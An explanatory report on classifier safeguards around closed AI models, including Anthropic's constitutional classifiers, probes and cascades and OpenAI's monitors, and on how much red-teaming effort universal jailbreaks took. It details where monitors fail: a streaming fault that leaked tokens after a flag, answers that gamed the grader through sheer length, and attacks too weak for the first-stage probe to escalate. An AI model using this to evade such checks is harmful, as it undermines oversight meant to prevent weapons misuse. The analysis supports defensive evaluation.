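# What classifier safeguards did to the cost of jailbreaking closed AI models

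## What is a classifier-guarded model, and how is the cost of an attack measured?

A classifier-guarded model is an AI language model that its developer runs with separate detectors, called classifiers, which check users' requests or the model's answers and can stop an exchange that looks dangerous. Developers use this arrangement for closed models, which stay on a company's servers, so users can only send text and read the replies. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this as a reason for guarding the weights.

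In refusal training, the older defence, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. This defence is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Because the same network produces both refusals and helpful answers, a prompt that changes how the model interprets a request can also change whether it refuses. Classifiers add a second obstacle. An input classifier checks the user's request, an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, and an exchange classifier checks the two together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that an attacker targeting that product has to get past both the model's refusals and every layer of the surrounding system.

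A guarded system is a model with blocking classifiers around it. An unguarded system has no blocking classifier for the domain in question and relies on refusal training alone.

Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for what counts. In the bounty programme behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one technique had to draw detailed answers to all ten questions. In a summary of its safeguards plan, Anthropic reserves its most serious label for techniques that extract detailed and accurate information on the majority of questions in a domain. A technique that worked on six questions in ten could meet that threshold but would have failed in the bounty programme.

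### Whether a system breaks, and at what price

The time and skill needed to jailbreak a model are more informative than whether it can be done, because it nearly always can. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier and that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. OpenAI accepted that outsiders might find new universal jailbreaks in its guarded product after launch. But fewer people could misuse a model that takes a specialist a month to break than one that a beginner can break in an afternoon.

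The cost of a jailbreak matters more if the harm takes many steps, as OpenAI and Anthropic both argue is true of biological weapons. OpenAI expects that a malicious user would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reasons that AI would contribute mostly through long processes with repeated interactions, many of them prone to fail at a bottleneck. An attacker whose trick works on only one question must find another for the next. Anthropic therefore concentrates on stopping techniques that would work for a whole project, and does not aim to stop every isolated leak.

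The argument is plausible, but outsiders can check only its outline because Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. The argument would also be weaker in any field where one good answer is enough to do damage.

### Units of cost

Most of the evidence on how many hours of skilled work an attack takes comes from red-teamers, people whom a developer pays or invites to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their hours are usually estimates, and the total depends on who is counted. For a week-long public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic estimated that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, excluding everyone who did not get past the first question. Including all 13,960 users raises the estimate above 10,000 hours. The smaller figure is the better guide to skilled work, though getting past one question is weak evidence of skill.

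Contest conditions also differ from those a real attacker would face. Contestants in that challenge could use an automatic grader to check immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to try the instructions out, which is far slower, so contest hours probably understate the effort. But the contest closed after seven days, and a determined group could keep going.

The effort of finding a technique is also separate from the effort of using it. A technique may take months of specialist work to find, and someone else may then copy it from a web page. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks has one axis for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and another for how much work and skill it takes to turn it into a running attack.

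**Number of queries.** Studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer by the study's grading rule. Even when this rate is low, repeated attempts can give an attacker a high chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 4% per attempt, fifty attempts give about an 87% chance. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a detector that catches a trick once will probably catch it again, so the formula overstates the attacker's chance. Even so, a success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts.

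**Dollars of model usage** are the bill for the queries, plus the bill for any other model that helps write them. This figure is easy to compute, but it is also easy to overrate because it leaves out the attacker's own work. Anthropic reported hours and prize money for its 2025 human tests, but no usage bill. The bounty programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is what a defender would pay to learn about a weakness. An attacker's costs could be well above or below that.

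**Capability lost.** A jailbreak can succeed and still return a poor answer, because the convoluted prompting that gets past a safeguard can also confuse the model. Researchers usually measure this loss by comparison with a helpful-only model, which the developer trained to help but not to refuse. Anthropic reports that some jailbreaks degrade the model substantially, and considers those unlikely to be of much use to an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, accounts for the loss by using a threshold based on whether the answers match an undefended model's in detail. However, detail doesn't guarantee correctness, so a long answer with a fatal mistake could still score well.

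**Risk of detection.** Every blocked exchange can leave a record linked to an account. OpenAI bans users who try to get help with biological threats and may notify the police in extreme cases. To test its enforcement pipeline, it ran two days of red-team traffic through it. The pipeline queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the pipeline can catch people who probe heavily from ordinary accounts, but weaker evidence that it can catch someone who spreads the work over many accounts, which OpenAI lists among the vulnerabilities it has to counter.

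These units can diverge widely for the same attack. Suppose an experienced attacker works for forty hours and sends 2,000 queries at two cents each. The classifiers block 1,500 of them, and the developer closes an account after every hundred blocks. The attacker ends up with a technique that works on every question in the domain, but the answers contain only half the steps a helpful-only model would give.

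The usage bill is $40, and the labour comes to $6,000 at $150 an hour. A newspaper could truthfully report that someone broke the system for $40 in usage fees, but that would leave out most of the cost. The attacker has also lost fifteen accounts, any of which might reveal their identity. The answers are only half complete, and their value depends on whether the missing half includes the steps the attacker could not have worked out alone.

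### The starting point in 2024

Tests by the British government indicate how little effort an attack took before developers began to describe classifiers that block weapons-related content. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tested five publicly available models from major laboratories. It ran the tests in April 2024, according to an AISI progress report, and published the results that May as *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. AISI concluded that all five models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, although it published jailbreak results for only four of them.

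The testers asked the models explicitly harmful questions, some from HarmBench, a public collection, and some from a private set on capabilities of particular concern. Without an attack, most models seldom complied, but one answered up to 28% of the private questions. The testers then used one simple attack per model, tuned on a small group of questions and checked on others. An automated grader, supplemented by human experts, judged whether the model complied on the first attempt and whether it complied at least once in five. With five attempts, all four models complied on almost every question.

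To test whether the attack made the models less capable, AISI compared their accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects before and after the attack, and found no substantial drop. This suggests that the attackers lost little answer quality, but the evidence is indirect because nobody graded the harmful answers for correctness.

The attacks therefore took very few queries, with up to five attempts per question through the standard API and at most a handful of calls to a second model to prepare the prompt. AISI did not report how many hours its staff spent devising the attacks, and it left better measures of how plausibly users would find and use them to future work. It also did not name the models. It said their safeguards came from fine-tuning, which makes them the closest to an unguarded baseline for that year, but some may also have had filters.

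### Who deployed blocking classifiers, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described blocking classifiers in their own public documents. Other large developers may run similar systems.

Before releasing its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI deployed another reasoning model to monitor for biological and chemical risk and block unsafe answers. OpenAI (2025) described a test of this monitor in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, published on April 16. The company simulated the blocking on 309 unsafe conversations from about a thousand hours of red-teaming, and the monitor missed four, a catch rate of 98.7%. The red-teamers had no chance to change tactics after a block, so this rate does not measure how well the monitor catches attackers who adapt. OpenAI said that it relied on additional human monitoring for those attackers.

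Anthropic followed about five weeks later with Claude Opus 4 and announced the model's protections on May 22 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Opus 4 was Anthropic's first release under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of the company's policy for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable and applied the tier as a precaution. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the classifiers as a guard against CBRN misuse, but a footnote in its longer report limits their initial scope to biological weapons. Earlier Claude models ran under a lower tier, whose measures against misuse included refusal training.

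On July 17, 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and ran a two-stage blocking system on all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools. On August 7, OpenAI put gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release, in the same capability class.

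Cybersecurity safeguards came next, in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5, accompanied the first model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, classifier-based monitors send high-risk traffic from this coding model to the less capable GPT-5.2. With this fallback to a weaker model, a flagged user may still get an answer instead of a refusal. On March 5, OpenAI extended its cyber protections to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

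In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. It chose to test them on this model before any wider release of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes cyber blocking on both model lines. For the later Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set the cyber classifiers to block a wider range of borderline requests than on its previous models, accepting that they would also block more harmless work.

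## How do the classifiers decide what to block?

How much a classifier blocks depends on which content the developer trains it to recognise and how high an exchange must score before the system stops it. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains how Anthropic made both choices, but leaves out some details to protect the system. The paper covers an early prototype, which participants in the bounty programme attacked, and an improved version that Anthropic built afterwards to deal only with chemical weapons. Most of the published detail concerns the improved version.

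### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic began with a list of rules in ordinary English, which it calls a constitution. One part names forbidden content, such as help with acquiring, producing or weaponising certain internationally controlled chemicals. The other part is much longer and names permitted content, such as explaining school chemistry, discussing the chemistry of baking and creating a fake ID. Anthropic does not want Claude to help forgers, but it relies on the model's own refusal training to prevent that. Fake IDs are on the permitted list because these classifiers are meant to detect only content related to chemical weapons. When Anthropic left harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons out of the training data, the classifiers became less accurate.

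Anthropic then used the rules to generate training data. A helpful-only model wrote requests covering all the categories, then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals, which would have made the data worse. This gave Anthropic labelled examples without anyone collecting and sorting real dangerous conversations. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate a new set. For further harmless examples, Anthropic used conversations from outside contractors, not from its customers.

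A classifier trained on only one form of each idea would be easy to evade, so Anthropic also produced many variants of every example. It reworded them, translated them, changed the standing instructions that come before a conversation and applied known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. The meaning stayed the same, so each variant kept the label of the original example. Adding more kinds of variation generally improved detection, as did using more data and a larger classifier.

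More training data did not always help. For the prototype, Anthropic had a model invent new attacks and added them to the training set. It dropped this step for the chemical-weapons version because the resulting, supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories to be labeled reliably.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Both classifiers are language models. For the chemical-weapons version, Anthropic started from a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained in how to behave. Copies with refusal training made worse classifiers, probably because that training had taught them a broad notion of harm that conflicted with the narrow one in the rules.

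The input classifier receives the whole request inside a template that describes what to look for, then completes a sentence stating whether the text is harmful. Anthropic also trained it to catch prompts designed to get around the output classifier.

The output classifier has to judge an answer while it is still appearing, because chatbots show their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the classifier ran only at the end, either the user would already have read the whole answer, or the system would have to hold it back and make every user wait. The classifier therefore needs to produce a score at each token, but its training labels apply only to complete answers and don't show at which token an answer became dangerous.

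Anthropic's solution was to train the classifier to predict, at every token, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises this quantity:

*L* = λ · *L*(text) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ), summed over *k* = 1, 2, …, *T*

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₖ is the classifier's estimate, after *k* tokens, of the probability of harm. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −ln *p*ₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*ₖ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.1 if the estimate is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The term *L*(text) is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. Anthropic kept it, with weight λ, to stabilise what the classifier had already learned about language.

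Because the sum covers every possible beginning of the answer, the classifier can keep its penalty low only by raising its estimate as soon as the text makes a dangerous ending more likely. The estimate is in effect a forecast. If half of the answers with a certain opening end in dangerous instructions, the best estimate after that opening is 50%, even though the user has seen nothing dangerous yet.

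The system irreversibly ends an answer as soon as one token scores above the threshold, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training on this running maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributes to the learning. Anthropic therefore started with the separate estimates and moved gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

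Anthropic tested whether the blocks came early enough, using 10,000 complete answers to jailbreak attempts. Where only the output classifier had caught the attempt, Anthropic cut the answer at the token that would have triggered the block. A language model then compared the text before the cut with a helpful-only model's answer. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. This rate is low, but it depends on an automated judge and on attacks that Anthropic assembled itself. The surrounding software also has to stop the answer promptly when the classifier flags it. During the bounty programme, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

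In Anthropic's tests, the sentence-completion method from the input classifier also worked better on answers than token-by-token scoring did. Anthropic still used token-by-token scoring in the output classifier, accepting somewhat weaker detection, because it was simpler to build into a live service.

### Choosing the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and a conversation is blocked if its score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. Anthropic fixed the number of false refusals it would tolerate, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit.

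Suppose a developer tests a single classifier on 10,000 harmless conversations and will accept false refusals on 0.5% of them. It ranks the conversations by score and sets the threshold so that only the top 50 would be blocked. It then runs a collection of jailbreak attempts through the classifier and counts how many score above the same threshold. With an input and an output classifier there are two thresholds, *a* and *b*, and many pairs would stay within the limit. The developer picks the pair that catches the most attacks:

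maximise *D*(*a*, *b*) subject to *F*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *c*

where *D* is the share of attacks caught, *F* is the share of harmless conversations blocked and *c* is the ceiling.

Anthropic required the classifiers to meet three limits on refusals. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, they could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point over an unguarded model's. On single-turn WildChat requests, the total false refusal rate could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the classifiers could add at most five percentage points to the refusal rate.

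This method explains why training on examples of permitted content improved the detection of forbidden content by more than 40%. A classifier trained on many harmless chemistry questions gives such questions lower scores. The developer can then lower the threshold without exceeding the ceiling on wrongly blocked requests, and more attacks score above the threshold.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the matching false refusal rate. Anthropic prioritized robustness in the bounty prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a system that customers would tolerate would resist attack.

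The ceilings apply to averages over mostly everyday conversations, so a system can stay within them and still refuse a working chemist far more often than other users. Detection is limited by the attacks used to tune it, and a classifier may score a new technique lower than any of the old ones.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier to counter attacks in which neither one had enough context to recognise the harm. The exchange classifier first scores the request by itself. As the model writes its answer, the classifier then scores it together with the request, in small batches of tokens. The system stores intermediate results so that the classifier does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

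Anthropic made the change with its existing input classifier, which it found already worked well on whole exchanges. But a larger classifier now had to read every answer, which increased the computation the safeguards needed by half. The change also cut the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities by more than half.

To save compute, Anthropic arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier checked all traffic and passed anything suspicious to a larger one, which used about three times as much compute. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collections. This sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier, whose threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

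The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging because its false alarms lead to a closer look by the larger classifier instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language summary of the research, compares this to referring a case to a manager. However, the larger classifier checks only what the small one flags, so it can't catch an attack the small one misses, even one it would have easily detected.

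The small classifier, which checks every exchange, accounts for most of the cascade's compute. If it uses one unit per exchange, and the larger classifier uses three but runs on only 10% of exchanges, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The small classifier's share is 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure. Running the larger classifier less often would save little, so Anthropic needed a way to check every exchange with much less compute.

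### A probe inside the model

While a language model writes, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers for each token, called activations, which it normally uses and discards. A linear probe takes these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *W* for the weights and *b* for a constant. The result *z*ₜ is a logit, a score that the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, +3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%.

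The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the guarded model has already computed. In Anthropic's example, which uses an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all the layers would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

A simple probe is also jumpy, and one odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, Anthropic therefore replaced each logit with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

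*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one jumps to +8, the average is about −1.4, still on the harmless side. Only a run of suspicious tokens will push the average to the harmful side. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in Anthropic's tests. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing one number instead of sixteen.

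The other difficulty goes back to labels that cover only whole conversations. Take two conversations that open with the same harmless sentences, after which one turns to weapons and the other does not. An ordinary training penalty would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening contains nothing to block. Anthropic changed the penalty so that each token counts according to how suspicious the probe finds it:

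*L* = Σ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, *p̄*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ e^(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The probability *p̄*ₜ comes from the smoothed logit, and the denominator sums over all the scored tokens *s* in the exchange. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. At that setting, a token with a smoothed logit of +3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later turns dangerous. But if it gives a token a confidently high score in a conversation that stays harmless, that token gets most of the weight and the penalty is severe. This suits a live system, where one flag is enough to end an answer.

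Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. The new penalty also did better than the 2025 method of gradually switching to a running maximum. The finished probe outperformed the cascade's small classifier and nearly matched the larger one. However, the exchanges were recordings of earlier attacks, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

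The probe was most useful when combined with a separate classifier. Its scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe detects different signs of harm. A weighted average of the probe's and the larger classifier's scores stopped more of the recorded attacks than either did alone. Anthropic chose the weights using the same data it used to report the result, which slightly inflates the average's measured performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

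In its summary, Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its final output. That may be true, but recorded attacks are a poor test of it. The later human red-teaming of the complete system is better evidence.

### One exchange through the finished system

In the production system, the probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. During a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, it passed on about 5.5%. For those exchanges only, the system combines the two logits:

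*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose that the probe sends any exchange with a logit above −1 to the classifier, and that the system blocks any exchange with a combined logit above 0. The numbers in this example are invented. A teacher asks for a lesson plan on laboratory safety. The first paragraphs of the answer score −3 on the probe, so they go to the teacher without the classifier running.

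The answer then reaches a passage on hazardous reactions, and the probe's logit rises to +1.2, a probability of about 77%. The classifier processes the request and the answer together and scores them as an ordinary safety lesson, with a logit of −4, or about 2%. The combined score is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −1.14, or about 24%, so the answer continues. If the classifier had returned +0.5, the combined score would have been about +0.89, and the system would have stopped the answer.

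The rule averages logits rather than probabilities, which gives more influence to whichever detector's score is closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging the probabilities 77% and 2% with the same weights would give 43%, much closer to a block.

With the same numbers, the cascade can also miss a dangerous exchange. Such an exchange might score only −1.5 on the probe but would have scored +6 on the classifier. The combined score would have been about +1.9, a clear block. But −1.5 is too low for the probe to pass the exchange on, so the classifier never runs and the user gets the answer.

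### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for ChatGPT agent six months before Anthropic published its redesign. A fast topic detector checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model examines the content more carefully and classifies the answer under a written taxonomy of biological threats.

OpenAI's taxonomy serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's constitution. The category an answer falls into determines whether the user may see it. The most serious category, weaponisation, covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to develop a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not enable anyone to carry out laboratory work. OpenAI also used the taxonomy to train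 the model and to select accounts for human review.

OpenAI required its topic detector to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted the resulting false alarms, whereas Anthropic set ceilings on false refusals. In testing, the detector caught 96%, and about 74% of what it flagged really was biology. The other 26% used some computing time, but a flag alone did not lead to a refusal. Anthropic tuned the small classifier in its cascade similarly, so the companies differ less in how they tune the lightweight check than in how they describe the final decision.

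OpenAI deliberately chose harder examples to test the reasoning monitor. They were jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases, all labelled by biology experts. The monitor caught about 84% of the content it should have caught, and about 65% of its flags were correct. Its results on ordinary traffic could be quite different. The 96% and 84% figures come from different test sets, so multiplying them would not give a detection rate for the whole monitor.

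More importantly, OpenAI's first detector screens for a subject, biology, while Anthropic's screens for signs of harm. Nearly every homework question a biology student asks ChatGPT agent will go to the reasoning monitor, whereas most of the same questions should pass Anthropic's probe without further checks. OpenAI's approach therefore costs more to run wherever biology is a common subject. But recognising a subject is probably easier than recognising bad intent, and OpenAI leaves the difficult judgement to a model that can reason about it. It is unclear from the published figures which approach stops more attacks, because the companies used different attacks and different grading.

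FAR.AI, an outside organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, saw an advantage in monitoring the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, because the reasoning gives the monitor more information about what the model is trying to do. But it thought OpenAI's safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the reasoning that this could become a single point of failure.

With the GPT-5.6 preview in 2026, OpenAI also began using activation classifiers on two of the models, Sol and Terra. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer in sensitive domains while the model is still writing it. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. NeuralTrust also reports that OpenAI still uses the two-tier monitor, which now covers cybersecurity as well as biology. If that account is right, OpenAI's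 system now resembles Anthropic's quite closely.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still lists classifiers as an extra layer around the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so a user's record can now affect the model's own answers.

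## How much effort did red-teamers need against guarded systems?

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of red-teaming effort. Since 2024, it has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of its classifiers. In the first test, nobody found a universal jailbreak in several thousand hours of combined work. In later tests a few people did, typically after a few dozen hours of individual work. Because there were so few successes, most comparisons between systems are less reliable than they appear.

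### The 2024 prototype test

Anthropic ran its first test through HackerOne, a company that manages programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They included academics, contractors with long experience of attacking language models, and motivated newcomers. Anthropic counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

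The participants had two months to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the prototype classifiers. Anthropic gave them ten CBRN questions and described the system's architecture to them. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the technique got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in total.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in its publicity comes from the low end of that range. Nobody kept timesheets, so Anthropic used usage logs, dividing the period into buckets of fixed length and crediting a participant with a whole bucket if they used the system during it. With five-minute buckets, which Anthropic used in a later test, someone who sent messages at 9:01, 9:03 and 9:21 would get credit for ten minutes. This method misses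 any planning done away from the system, and it counts a single message as a full bucket of work.

To check the logs, Anthropic also paid participants $50 per survey response to report their hours, and told them the payment did not depend on the answer. It spent almost $3,000 on this, enough for about 60 responses at most. It then estimated the uncertainty in the total with a bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the data. Anthropic warns that relying on self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high. The mean works out to about 26 hours per active participant.

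To grade the answers, Anthropic put each question to helpful-only models and used their answers to write a rubric listing the key information a full answer would contain. A language model then scored each red-teamer's answer against the rubric, and an answer passed if it got at least half the average helpful-only score. For example, if helpful-only answers averaged 14 out of 20 points, a red-teamer's answer would need at least 7 to pass.

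Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required about as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and the most successful participant passed on six across all their reports.

One report at first seemed to succeed on all ten. Anthropic traced this to the software fault that let text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count the report. Excluding it was right for measuring the classifiers, but a real attacker would have kept the answers, so the prototype system as a whole arguably failed once.

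The requirement of ten out of ten was also strict. The nine best reports passed on at least seven out of ten, close to the six out of eight that Anthropic later classed as a high-risk vulnerability. But Anthropic thinks many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points through sheer length.

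The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports passed for the hardest question, but more than 30 passed for the easiest.

Anthropic used the best participant's result to model how partial success would affect a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, assuming the steps are independent and equally hard. In Anthropic's model, the attacker still gets partial information at steps without a detailed answer, which might be enough for some of them. Anthropic describes the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

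Zero successes in 4,720 hours also does not rule out a fairly high success rate. If people find universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, that rate could be as high as about one every 1,600 hours, at 95% confidence. The prototype was also too strict for Anthropic to sell as a product.

### The February 2025 public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats with the system.

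Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic decided that one of the four, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It judged another participant's technique borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their techniques did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The difference matters for a long project with many more questions, though any of the four techniques would have served equally well for an attacker who needed only those eight answers.

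The five days of resistance are a little less impressive than they sound, because Anthropic offered no prize money at the start. On February 5, the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all the levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first successes came about three days later. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Grading errors probably had little effect on the outcome. The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, but most participants ran it again. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who reached the last level but failed it.

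Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. In a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering blocks, and could have updated the classifiers once it noticed a successful technique. A real attacker might therefore have had less time than the winners to exploit a weakness.

### Four systems under attack

Anthropic later ran similar bounty programmes on four classifier systems, this time with eight CBRN questions each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because red-teamers attacked some systems much more than others. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The rates and discovery times below are Anthropic's. The 95% intervals are calculated from its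 counts.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 27 hours on average for four universal attacks |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 100 hours for one universal attack |
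| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 33 hours on average for high-risk attacks |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 30 hours for the one high-risk attack |

The separate input and output classifiers have the same basic design as the prototype that nobody broke in 2024. This time, four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an undefended model. Anthropic's plain-language summary mentions only one universal jailbreak against its first generation of classifiers, presumably the one from February 2025. People who read only the summary would therefore think that design held up better than it did.

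Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the cascade to answer every question in detail similar to an undefended model's. But Anthropic says in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic does not say who they were or how many hours they needed.

That footnote is a good reason to distrust a bounty that turns up no such attack. Participants had sent 569,000 queries without finding one, although several existed. Anthropic reports no equivalent attempt by outside experts, successful or not, on the production system. Its statement that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak for that system covers only 1,736 hours of work by the red-teamers who took part.

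### How much can one finding show?

The production system has the lowest rate in the table, and Anthropic calls its results the strongest of the four. But the rate is based on a single finding, so one more would have doubled it.

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives a sense of the uncertainty. If the true rate would produce μ findings on average, the probability of exactly *k* findings is

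P(*k*) = e^(−μ) × μ^*k* ÷ *k*!

A 95% interval leaves out the values of μ that would make the observed count surprising. For one finding, the lower limit is the μ at which one or more findings would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

The upper limit is the μ at which one or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both limits by 198 gives about 0.0001 to 0.028 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. For the separate classifiers, which had 13 findings, the same method gives limits of 6.92 and 22.23. Dividing those by 695 gives about 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries.

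The two ranges overlap from 0.010 to 0.028. The production system could be more than a hundred times as hard to break per query as the separate classifiers, about equally hard, or somewhat easier. If they still had only one finding, red-teamers would have needed to send about 560,000 queries to bring the production system's range entirely below that of the separate classifiers.

A direct comparison of the two systems is fairer, because overlapping intervals do not prove that they are equally strong. Red-teamers sent the two systems 893,000 queries in total, 22% of them to the production system, and found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities. If the systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of being in the production system, and the chance of finding at most one there would be about 15%. The data somewhat support Anthropic's conclusion, but luck could easily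 explain the gap.

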